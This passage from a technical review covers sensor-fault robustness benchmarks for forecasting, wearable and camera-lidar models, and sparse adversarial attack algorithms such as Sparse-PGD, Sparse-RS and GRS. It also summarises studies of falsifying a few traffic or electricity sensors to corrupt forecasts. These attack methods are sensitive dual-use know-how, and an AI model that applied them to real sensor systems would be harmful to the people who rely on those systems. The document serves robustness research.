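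Brandt and colleagues also trained the TST transformer in three other ways. Channel masking blanks random channels during training, adversarial training adds small harmful changes to the inputs, and fault-based pretraining first trains the network to reconstruct recordings that contain artificial faults. All three lowered the relative error but raised the clean error by 20 to 33 per cent. Because relative error is a ratio to clean error, a higher clean error lowers it even if the model handles faults no better than before.

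With masking, the relative error fell by 14 per cent, from 1.716 to 1.482, but the clean error rose by 27 per cent. As a result, the normalised error under corruption rose from 1.476 to 1.618. On average, the masked model gives worse estimates than the ordinary transformer both when all sensors work and when one is faulty.

Adversarial training lowered the error under corruption by only 3 per cent. Fault-based pretraining lowered it by 11 per cent, but on heart rate the error under corruption rose from 12.5 to 23.5 beats per minute, slightly worse than the naive predictor. Both methods had an advantage in these tests, because the pretraining used offsets, noise and blanked channels, which resemble several of the test faults, and Brandt and colleagues chose the adversarial training settings by checking them against similar faults.

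Masking worked much better when the system knew which channel was faulty and replaced it with that channel's average, the value the masked model had seen in training. The masked model's relative error was then 1.034, compared with 1.718 for the ordinary transformer. It also had the lowest absolute error of all nine models across the datasets, so its low relative error does not come from being inaccurate to begin with. For heart rate, however, its error with a replaced channel was 13.2 beats per minute, compared with 8.2 for ModernTCN. The experiment also assumes a detector that finds every faulty channel and never flags a working one.

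### Forecasting models

Forecasting benchmarks show a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six datasets, including measurements from a water treatment plant and electricity transformers. The models used 90 time steps to forecast the next 30. Each disturbance affected 10 per cent of the sensors.

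For each type of disturbance, the error on clean data is divided by the error under the disturbance, and this ratio is averaged over all severities. The robustness score is the product of these averages, where 1 means no damage. The score falls quickly as types are added, so a model that scored 0.9 on each of ten disturbances would get only 0.35 overall.

DLinear, a simple linear model, had both the lowest clean error (0.26) and the lowest robustness score (0.28). LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next, had the highest robustness score (0.64) and a clean error of 0.50. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks give more weight to recent readings, so earlier faults affect them less, but they did not test this. The scores vary widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.38. Because the score is relative, the model with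 the higher score is not necessarily the better one for a plant with faulty sensors. A disturbance would have to nearly double DLinear's squared error to bring it up to LSTM's clean error.

SensorFault-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, also reports absolute errors. It uses eight types of fault and takes each model's result on the type that harms it most, averaged over all severities. These are some of the results for the 862 freeway detectors, as squared errors on standardised data.

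| Forecaster | Clean error | Error under worst fault type | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, a transformer | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.676 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.265 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained model used without further training | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.911 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | 1.177 |
| Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.210 |

Repeating the previous day gives one of the lowest ratios and the highest errors. DLinear has the lowest ratio here, but on a Beijing air-pollution dataset it has the highest of the seven forecasters tested, at 1.628. ModernTCN has a slightly lower error than PatchTST when all fault severities are equally common, but PatchTST does better when mild faults are more common, with an error of 0.624 against 0.666. These ratios use squared errors, so they are not directly comparable with those in MuViS-C. Chronos-2's ratio of 1.911 would be about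 1.4 on the MuViS-C scale.

The most harmful type of fault depends on what the model forecasts. Noise was usually the worst when the target was a single quantity, such as a wind turbine's power, while missing data and stuck sensors were the worst when the model forecast every channel. To check this, Windmann and colleagues restricted the forecasts for an electricity transformer to its oil temperature. At the original forecast length of 96 hours, the worst fault for all seven models changed from missing data or a stuck sensor to a fault that distorts the values. A likely reason is that a channel's own history is the best guide to its future, and a model that forecasts every channel has to forecast the broken ones too.

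None of the seven defences in SensorFault-Bench helped on every dataset. Adversarial training lowered the average ratio by 0.136 on the air-pollution data and 0.059 on the wind-power data, but raised it by 0.023 on the freeway data. Training on artificial faults of other types lowered the freeway ratio by 0.025, but on the air-pollution and wind data it raised the ratio in some training runs and lowered it in others. Rescaling each input window separately lowered the clean error on the freeway data by 0.063 but raised the ratio by 0.267, so someone who looked only at clean error would have chosen it.

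### Cameras and lidar

Self-driving cars commonly combine camera and lidar data to detect objects and locate them in three dimensions. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It simulated 16 types of corruption at three severities, including lost camera images, missing lidar beams, fog and snow. Its main measure is the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 100.

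The most accurate detector on clean data, Is-Fusion, scored 74.0 and kept 62 per cent of that score on average under corruption. CMT scored slightly lower on clean data, at 72.9, but kept 67 per cent, so its score under corruption was higher, at about 49 against 46. BEVFusion scored 71.4 on clean data and kept only 55 per cent. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), an earlier benchmark of five detectors, also found that robustness varied with the type of corruption and the fusion method.

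Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each has its own set of corruptions. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its detector kept about 94 per cent of its nuScenes detection score under the corruptions in nuScenes-C. That is far above any result in MSC-Bench, but the detector may be more robust or the corruptions may be milder.

Lidar faults usually do more damage than camera faults. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found this for every detector it tested, and *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) attributes this to fusion methods relying primarily on lidar.

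*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes models that do worse when they fuse a corrupted sensor with a good one than when they use the good one alone. The task was to label every part of a scene by class and by individual object. Corruption lowered the quality scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points. A model that estimates how reliable the camera is, and gives it less weight when it seems unreliable, lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, while a strong conventional method lost about 5.

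### Several faults at once

A test with one faulty sensor can miss a serious weakness. For example, the median of the five thermometers in the first section barely moves when one sticks at 40 degrees, but it is 40 when three do. MuViS-C cannot reveal such a weakness because it corrupts only one channel at a time, which Brandt and colleagues list among its limitations.

In SensorFault-Bench, the missing-data fault affects every channel and the other faults affect up to half of them, but each test uses only one type of fault. Windmann and colleagues also ran a separate check with a fixed number of faulty channels in each test. On the air pollution dataset, going from three faulty channels to six raised the forecasters' average ratio under the worst fault by 0.25. On the other three datasets, going from a quarter of the channels to half raised it by 0.12 to 0.15. The ranking of the models by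 ratio changed little, which suggests that tests with fewer faulty channels can still help in choosing a forecaster.

Different faults can do much more damage together than separately. In MSC-Bench, losing some camera images or some of the lidar's returning pulses had little effect on object detection, but losing both at once reduced the scores substantially. This would be expected if each sensor can partly make up for the other. Testing the two faults only separately would miss this weakness.

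Weather can impair several sensors at once. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) therefore simulates fog, rain and snow by corrupting both camera and lidar data, but changes only the camera images for night. Performance may not decline steadily as conditions worsen. The detectors in MSC-Bench were stable in fog with a visibility of 300 or 150 metres, but their scores dropped sharply at 50 metres.

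### Faults that nobody chose

A benchmark average also depends on how often each fault appears in the tests. MuViS-C gives every channel and fault type equal weight, although a real device may have one fragile sensor that causes most of its failures. Windmann and colleagues say their scores do not estimate how often faults occur in use, and that engineers should validate a model against faults recorded from their own system.

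The crossing severity represents an attack better than the averages do, because it depends on the most harmful combination of fault and channel, which an attacker would look for. But every fault in MuViS-C follows one of ten simple formulas, and the benchmark applies the same formula to the whole test set. An attacker who controls the wrist device's pulse sensor could set each of its 512 readings separately in every window. No fault in the benchmark made xLSTM-Mixer's heart-rate estimates as bad as the naive predictor's, but a false pulse signal designed to do so might.

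## How sparse attacks are computed

Attack algorithms search for the most harmful false readings within a budget. Researchers developed most of them on image classifiers, so the inputs in published tests are usually pixels. The same calculations work on a table of sensor readings.

### Choosing inputs and values

In the notation of the first section, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(X + Δ), y), subject to ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k and l ≤ X + Δ ≤ u.

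The limits l and u are the lowest and highest values each input can take, such as the two ends of a gauge's range. The attacker has to decide which inputs to change and by how much. *Sparse-PGD* separates these decisions by writing Δ = p ⊙ m, where p is a table of changes, m is a table of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. If m is fixed, finding p is an ordinary attack problem that projected gradient descent (PGD) handles well. Finding m is harder because its entries can only be 0 or 1, so the algorithm cannot adjust them in small steps.

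Some algorithms instead look for the smallest number of changed inputs that makes a classifier wrong. They can reach a success rate near 100 per cent by changing more inputs, so that rate means little without the number of inputs changed. For attacks with a fixed budget, researchers usually report *robust accuracy*, the percentage of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy. A model that estimates a quantity, such as heart rate, has no natural line between right and wrong, so the tester reports the size of the error or sets a threshold beyond which an estimate counts as wrong.

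### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier has five channels with weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Its current score is 1.0, and the class changes if the score falls below zero. The attacker may change each channel by at most 1.

The best single target is the first channel, because it has the largest weight. Lowering it by 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.1, so no attack on one channel succeeds. If the attacker also raises the second channel by 1, the score falls to −0.4. An attack on all five channels can move the score by 2.1 for each unit of change, so it needs a change of only about 0.48 on each.

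This classifier withstands any attack that changes every channel by up to 0.4, since the score then moves by at most 0.84, but falsifying two channels can defeat it. As with the weighted sum of thermometers, the worst attack on k channels changes the k with the largest absolute weights. If the largest permitted change differs between channels, the attacker ranks them by absolute weight times that change.

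### Why nonlinear models need a search

In a nonlinear model, the effect of changing one channel can depend on the others. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two pressure gauges reads above 2, and both read 3. Lowering one reading to 0 does not stop the alarm, because the other is still 3. An algorithm that tests one channel at a time would rate both gauges as useless targets, even though lowering both readings would stop the alarm.

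To be sure of finding the worst attack on 3 of 50 channels, the attacker would have to look for the worst values in each of the 19,600 possible sets. With 3 of the 862 freeway detectors from the previous section, there are about 106 million sets. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard note in *SparseFool* (2019) that finding the smallest successful set is NP-hard in general.

The search is easy if the model has few channels. The wrist device has six, which make only 15 pairs, so a tester can run PGD on every pair. For larger models, the practical algorithms all take shortcuts, and none is guaranteed to find the worst set.

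### Greedy selection

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), published in 2016, chooses which inputs to change using the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every class score with respect to every input. JSMA gives each input a saliency score, which is high if changing the input would raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the others. The algorithm changes the most salient inputs, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the model outputs the chosen class.

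JSMA needs full access to the model. It is also slow on large inputs because it compares pairs of input values it could change. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which form about 11 billion pairs, so Modas and colleagues did not test JSMA on photographs of this size.

### Boundary geometry

SparseFool also uses gradients, but it works with the *decision boundary*, the surface in the space of inputs where the model's output changes from one class to another. It has four steps:

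1. Find a nearby point just across the boundary by making small changes to all inputs.
2. Treat the boundary around that point as flat. The gradients there give each input a weight, as in a linear classifier.
3. Change the input with the largest absolute weight until the score reaches the flat boundary. If the input reaches its limit first, continue with the next largest weight.
4. Check the real model. If the class has not changed, because the true boundary is curved, start again from the new point.

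In the linear example, if only the first channel changed, it would have to change by 1.11 to reach the boundary. SparseFool would stop at the limit of 1 and then change the second channel by 0.2.

Modas and colleagues compared the early methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. On an undefended network, SparseFool and JSMA both succeeded on every image. SparseFool typically changed about 13 of the 1,024 pixels and took 0.7 seconds, while JSMA changed about 40 and took 8.7 seconds. An evolutionary search called the one-pixel attack needed to change only about two pixels, but took 167 seconds.

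Their experiments also show why an attack has to keep inputs within their valid range while it searches. A simpler version that ignored this range fooled a network on almost every photograph by changing 0.037 per cent of the pixels, but on only 13 per cent of photographs after the researchers clipped the altered pixels to the range. A sensor attack would have the same problem if it relied on readings that the sensor cannot produce.

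### Random search

Sparse-RS (2022) needs no gradients. It alters a set of k pixels and, at each step, swaps some of them for others picked at random. It sets each colour of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum, also at random. It keeps the swap only if the model comes closer to a mistake. The usual measure of this is the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It swaps most of the set at first and only one or two pixels at a time towards the end.

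A search for a sparse attack is much faster if it keeps only the useful swaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calculates the difference for a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may alter 20 pixels and needs at least ten helpful ones. A search that keeps its useful swaps collects the helpful pixels one by one and needs about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every change, and whose choices carry no information about which pixels are helpful, succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

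Sparse-RS needs only the model's class scores, so it can attack a model whose parameters are secret. Researchers usually allow it 10,000 queries per image, which an attacker may find difficult to send to a working system. *Decision-based* attacks, such as the one on image segmentation in *SegPAR* (2026), need only the model's final decisions.

### Searching for a mask and values together

The Sparse-PGD algorithm uses gradients to improve the mask m and the changes p at the same time. Because it cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones gradually, it gives every input a continuous score and builds the mask from these scores. Each step works as follows:

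1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered input.
2. Move the values in p in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the permitted range.
3. Adjust the scores according to how much each input's proposed change would raise the loss.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k inputs with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.

If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still fails, the algorithm draws new random scores, which helps it move away from a poor set of inputs.

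The algorithm has two versions. The *projected* version updates p only for the inputs in the current mask, which focuses the search on their values. The *unprojected* version updates p for all inputs, so an input outside the mask may already have a harmful value when the algorithm selects it.

An older method, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on all inputs and then keeps only the k largest changes. It often gets stuck on a poor set of inputs. The next table gives results from *Sparse-PGD* for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels. The running times are for the network in the last column.

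| Attack | Access needed | Minutes per 1,000 images | Robust accuracy of an ordinary network (%) | Robust accuracy of a network trained against Sparse-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 93.9 | 89.8 |
| SparseFool | Gradients | 92 | 17.5 | 88.3 |
| PGD₀ | Gradients | 750 | 0.4 | 86.1 |
| Sparse-RS | Class scores | 59 | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | Gradients | 42 | 0.0 | 84.6 |
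| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Gradients | 45 | 0.0 | 81.7 |

SparseFool is at a disadvantage in this test because it was designed to minimise the number of changes rather than work within a fixed budget. The other attacks defeat the ordinary network on almost every image by changing 2 per cent of the pixels.

Sparse-PGD needs fewer steps than Sparse-RS, but not necessarily less computation. On one network trained against small changes to every pixel, its successful attacks took 274 steps on average, compared with 691 for Sparse-RS. Both attacks evaluate the model once per step, but Sparse-PGD also computes a gradient, which takes about as much computation as two more evaluations. Its 274 steps are therefore equivalent to about 822 evaluations, more than the 691 Sparse-RS needs.

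An attacker without access to the gradients can run Sparse-PGD on a substitute model. Images altered this way to fool one undefended network also fooled a network of a different design in 40 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the networks and the version of the attack. For Sparse-RS, the figures were 28 and 37 per cent.

### How weak attacks make models look robust

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. An attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget or because the algorithm didn't find one, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

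Testing a network against a single attack can overstate its robustness. The network trained against Sparse-PGD has a robust accuracy of over 80 per cent against both versions of that attack but only 61.8 per cent against Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients. Training has probably made the gradients less useful for finding harmful changes without removing all of those changes. Another network, trained against PGD₀, had a robust accuracy of 56.0 per cent against that attack, but stronger attacks reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

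Random search can also be the weaker attack. *Sparse-PGD* reports a test on traffic signs in which the attacker could change 600 of about 50,000 pixels. A network trained against PGD₀ was 37.6 per cent accurate under Sparse-RS and 0.0 per cent accurate under Sparse-PGD. The 10,000 random trials used by Sparse-RS were too few for so many pixels.

*Sparse-AutoAttack* combines the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. Each of the three attacks runs for up to 10,000 steps, and the model fails on an image if any of them succeeds. To save time, the later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, the suite took 148 minutes per 1,000 images and left a robust accuracy of 61.7 per cent, almost exactly the same as Sparse-RS alone.

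### A stronger single attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces *Gradient-guided Random Search* (GRS), which combines the two approaches. Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. But it uses the gradient to favour promising pixels, to decide which ones to drop, and to choose between the minimum and maximum for each new value. It also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

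Gradients do not reliably predict the effects of the large changes that a sparse attack makes. In tests on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small changes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28. On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, it was negative. The gradient was more useful for choosing a new pixel's value. On the nine networks, using it identified the best of the eight combinations of extreme colours in 26 to 36 per cent of cases, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

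GRS therefore uses gradients only to suggest changes. In a test where it accepted every suggestion, the attack became much weaker, and robust accuracy rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. The next table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for five of the networks. ImageNet contains larger photographs, here 224 × 224 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result of whichever version was stronger.

| Network | Budget in pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
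|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against small changes | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In 17 of 18 such comparisons, GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it. GRS needs the equivalent of three model evaluations per step, while the full suite needs up to seven. Another recent attack, σ-zero (2025), left robust accuracies of 19 to 37 per cent on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 3 to 12 per cent for GRS. On two of the five ImageNet networks, σ-zero and GRS were about equally strong. However, σ-zero minimises the number of changes, so a test with a fixed budget does not suit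 it.

Even GRS misses some successful attacks. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, it missed 263 images that Sparse-AutoAttack broke, though it broke 455 that Sparse-AutoAttack missed. Running both gives a lower robust accuracy than either alone, and a better attack may lower it further.

### Limiting the total change

Some attacks limit the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the number of changed inputs. The set of permitted changes is then convex, which makes the search easier. In the linear example, the smallest total change that reaches the boundary is 1.2, with 1 on the first channel and 0.2 on the second. An ℓ1 limit can therefore favour sparse attacks without requiring them.

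Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how far ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to a few inputs. They kept the limit on the total change but also capped the change to each input. They ran three attacks on six pairings of an ordinary network and a set of images. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95 per cent of its original success with a cap of one eighth of the input's range or less.

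At these caps, the median attack kept 97 per cent of its success, while the largest single change shrank by 80 per cent. The effective number of altered inputs, which measures how widely the change is spread, nearly tripled. In one ImageNet test, the success rate fell only from 89 to 85 per cent when the cap was less than 2 per cent of the range. Results varied more for networks with adversarial training. On two transformers trained against small changes, one attack needed the full range to keep 95 per cent of its success.

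The attack has to apply the cap during the search. One attack succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time when it searched within the cap, but 3.8 per cent when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished changes. Clipping removes part of the change after the search has ended, so the algorithm can't compensate elsewhere.

An ℓ1 test is a poor substitute for testing with a few false sensors, because a successful attack may change many inputs slightly. The results might also differ for a model with only a few channels of unequal importance. In the linear example, capping each channel at 0.5 forces the attacker to use four channels and raises the total change needed from 1.2 to 2.0. Images have thousands of inputs, so an attacker can probably find substitutes for the capped ones more easily.

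### Selecting whole channels

An attack whose budget is a number of whole channels has to select inputs in groups. The image attacks above do this with a pixel's three colour values, which count as one change. *Sparse-PGD* extends this to any group of inputs, including whole rows and columns of an image.

In sensor data, each channel is a column of the input table. The algorithm keeps one score per channel and adjusts it by adding up the effects of the proposed changes at all time steps. It then selects the k channels with the highest scores and sets the mask to 1 for their entire columns. The changes in p can still differ from one time step to the next. To attack one channel of the wrist device, the algorithm compares six scores and produces 512 false readings.

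The other methods need similar adjustments. A greedy attack can rank channels by the sum of their absolute gradients over time, and a random search can swap whole channels. Sensor channels don't overlap, so the ones an attack has changed are easy to count. Overlapping patches in an image are harder to count because different sets of patches can cover the same altered pixels.

Gradients seem to help more when the attacker has to choose values for a whole group. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, changing one row of 32 pixels reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 1.0 per cent with Sparse-PGD, but only to 22.5 per cent with an adapted Sparse-RS. On larger photographs with 224 pixels per row, accuracy after the attack was 5.2 per cent with Sparse-PGD and 54.8 per cent with Sparse-RS. An attacker using random search has to guess many values at once, and would probably have the same difficulty with a long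 sensor recording.

Grouping the altered values can also make an attack weaker, even when their number stays the same. In a test on an object detector, changing 1,600 scattered pixels reduced its accuracy score from 55.1 to 15.5. Changing 100 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which also cover at most 1,600 pixels, reduced the score only to 40.1. One reason is that scattered pixels can affect more of the objects in a picture. Results for scattered readings therefore don't predict how much damage one false sensor would do.

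Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed budget with a smooth penalty. Applied to sensor channels, the penalty for channel c would be

1 − exp(−‖Δ_c‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖Δ_c‖ is the Euclidean length of the changes to that channel and σ is a small constant. The penalty is 0 for an untouched channel and close to 1 for a heavily altered one, so the sum over all channels is roughly the number of altered channels. With σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.5 has a penalty of almost exactly 1, while a change of length 0.05 has a penalty of about 0.12. Unlike a count, this function has a useful gradient.

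The attack succeeded on every image in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it does not fix the number of altered groups in advance. To test a model against two false sensors, a researcher would have to adjust the penalty weight until the attack altered no more than two, or use a method with a fixed limit.

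## Attack experiments on sensor data

Researchers have also run attacks on sensor recordings from roads, electricity customers, wearable devices and the atmosphere. They change numbers in a file, rather than tampering with real sensors, and measure how a trained model responds.

### One detector in a road network

A traffic forecasting model uses recent speeds from every detector in a network to predict future speeds at all of them. In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) measured how much damage an attacker can do by altering a single detector's readings. They tested STGCN, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet on speeds from 200 detectors in California. All three models are *graph neural networks*, which treat the detectors as points in a network and pass information along the links between them. The attacker knew the whole model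 and could change one detector's readings by up to 15 kilometres per hour, a variation that often occurs in the recorded data.

The most harmful false readings depend on future traffic, which the attacker does not know. The attacker therefore tries to push the forecast towards the opposite of current conditions, using the lowest speed in the dataset as the target when traffic is fast and the highest when it is slow.

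An evolutionary search chooses which detector to attack, starting with the ten best-connected detectors and then trying others. It scores each candidate by how many detectors' forecasts are wrong by more than 5 kilometres per hour when the candidate reports false speeds. In a test on STGCN, the search found the same detector as an exhaustive search in about 40 per cent less time.

The table shows the relative increase in error, in per cent, for forecasts 15 minutes ahead.

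| Attack | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest detector, designed changes up to 15 km/h | 15.2 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Weakest detector, random noise on the same scale | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Best-connected detector, designed changes up to 15 km/h | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| All 200 detectors, changes of 2 km/h | 15.4 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| All 200 detectors, changes of 3 km/h | 27.3 | 24.4 | 25.8 |

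An increase of 15 per cent would raise an average error of 5 per cent to about 5.8 per cent, which is modest for the network as a whole. But 17 to 22 of the 200 detectors had an increase of more than 30 per cent. Designed changes also did seven to nine times as much damage as random noise on the same detector.

The best-connected detector was a poor target. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest that its neighbours protect it, because the model combines their readings with its own.

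### A tenth of the detectors

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) let the attacker falsify the speeds from 10 per cent of the detectors. Each false speed could differ from the true one by up to half the full range of speeds in the data. Their main test used 325 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area and the model Graph WaveNet, which took an hour of speeds and forecast the next hour.

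In one example, the attacker controlled a randomly chosen tenth of the detectors and changed their speed readings by less than 50 per cent. Accuracy fell by 60.4 per cent at those detectors in the morning peak, and by up to 47.23 per cent at neighbouring detectors with unaltered readings.

These percentages are easy to misread. Elsewhere, Liu, Liu and Jiang describe a tripling of the average error, from 1.975 to 6.133, as a degradation of 67.8 per cent, because they divide the increase by the error after the attack. If they calculated the figures in the opening example the same way, the error grew about 2.5-fold at the attacked detectors and up to 1.9-fold at their neighbours.

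With this many detectors, the choice of which ones to attack mattered less for Graph WaveNet. Using gradients to pick them gave an error of 6.13, and picking them at random gave 5.90. For another model, MTGNN, an attack with gradient-based selection raised the error from 2.15 to 16.03, while a simpler attack on random detectors raised it only to 5.77. Results also depended on the data. On 207 detectors in Los Angeles, the strongest attack raised Graph WaveNet's error by only a quarter, from 6.35 to 7.94.

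The gradient-based method picks a new tenth of the detectors as traffic changes, so over a day the attacker might need access to far more than a tenth of them.

Liu, Liu and Jiang also tried adversarial training, which reduced the model's error under four simpler attacks from about 6.2 to about 2.5 and raised its error on clean data only from 2.03 to 2.09. They did not report how the retrained model performed against their own strongest attack.

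### How a false reading reaches healthy sensors

A graph layer updates the value for each sensor by combining it with the values of its neighbours:

hᵢ′ = φ(Σⱼ eᵢⱼ · W · hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the current list of features for sensor j, W is a table of learned weights, eᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from j to i, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The sum covers sensor i and its neighbours.

Suppose five detectors, A to E, stand in a row along a road, and each layer averages every detector's value with those of its immediate neighbours. Detector C reports a speed 30 too low. The table shows how much the attack changes each value.

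| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| After two layers | −5 | −6.7 | −10 | −6.7 | −5 |

After two layers, the false reading has affected all five detectors. The averaging that spreads the error also dilutes it, so the error at C is smaller than it was at first. With L layers, an error can travel up to L links. Graph WaveNet also learns links from the data, so it can connect detectors that are far apart on the road.

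Trained layers do not simply average, and they can amplify an error. Liu, Liu and Jiang prove an upper limit for this. If the attacker changes k sensors, each by a total length of at most ε, the squared length of the error after L layers is at most

(λβC)²ᴸ · ε² · k,

where λ limits the size of the learned weights, β limits the steepness of φ, and C is the largest number of neighbours. The limit grows exponentially with the number of layers, but it can be far from the real damage. In the example above, λ and β are 1 and C is 3 (counting the detector itself), so two layers could enlarge the error up to ninefold, from 30 to 270. Its actual length after two layers is about 15.

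An attention layer works differently because it calculates the strength of each link from the current inputs. It gives each pair of channels a score sᵢⱼ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

If four channels have equal scores, each gets a weight of 25 per cent. A false reading that raises its own channel's score by 3 increases that channel's weight to 87 per cent. The attacker can therefore change both the value a channel passes on and how much that value affects the other channels. If the layer compares all channels with each other, the error can reach every channel in one step.

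Liu, Liu and Jiang tested one graph model with attention, ASTGCN. Its error rose from 2.36 to 5.29, a smaller increase than for Graph WaveNet. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show whether attention helps or harms.

As with late fusion, a separate model for each detector would limit the error to one forecast, but it could not use a traffic jam at one detector to predict slower traffic at the next.

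### Corrupting a forecast from outside

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tests more directly how errors spread, because the attacker is not allowed to alter the series whose forecast they want to corrupt. The model, DeepVAR, forecasts ten series together. In the main experiment, these are the hourly electricity use of ten customers, and the model uses 96 hours of readings to forecast the next 24.

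The attacker knows the model and can change up to k of the other nine series, altering each reading by up to half of the largest value in the model's recent input. The attacker aims to halve or double the forecast of the first customer's use in the final hour. The model predicts a range of possible values, so the paper measures error with the weighted quantile loss, which compares this range with the true value and is 0 for a perfect forecast.

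One version of the attack computes changes to all permitted series and keeps the k series with the largest changes. The other learns a probability distribution and draws the altered series from it at random. The table gives the loss for both attacks on the undefended model, and for the random attack on models with three different defences.

| Series altered | Fixed attack, no defence | Random attack, no defence | Random attack, noise in training | Random attack, smoothing | Random attack, mini-max training |
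|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Without a defence, the fixed attack raised the loss by 20 per cent with one altered series and doubled it with five. The random attack did more damage, but it stays within its budget of k series only on average, so it sometimes alters more.

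An attack on a few series does not always work. In a test on the occupancy of San Francisco car lanes, the attacker tried to corrupt the forecasts for two lanes. Altering the data from one to three other lanes left the loss between 0.215 and 0.243, compared with 0.228 without an attack. Under the fixed attack, the loss rose to 0.464 only when the attacker could alter the data from all the other lanes.

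The attacker also needs to know how the model relates the series to each other. False readings designed to fool a model of a single customer raised DeepVAR's loss for another customer from 0.288 to 0.322, while readings designed against DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390.

The first defence adds random noise to the training data. The second, *randomised smoothing*, also averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of each input. The third, mini-max training, is adversarial training against a version of the random attack that keeps adapting to the model. When the random attack altered one series, all three defended models had a higher loss than the undefended one. Mini-max training was the best defence against attacks on five or more series. On the car-lane data, it reduced the loss under the strongest fixed attack from 0.464 to 0.197.

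The measurements in the table also appear noisy. Under mini-max training, the loss falls from 0.808 to 0.527 when the attacker may alter five series instead of three. Being allowed to alter more series cannot weaken an attacker who chooses well, so either the attack algorithm missed better attacks or chance had a large effect.

The paper also proves that an attack can shift the smoothed forecast's cumulative probabilities by at most (√d / σ) · ‖Δ‖, where d is the number of series, σ is the noise level and ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of all the changes. Because probabilities cannot shift by more than 1, with ten series and σ = 0.1 this limit gives no information once ‖Δ‖ exceeds about 0.03. It is therefore of little use against large changes to a few series.

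### A hacked ankle device

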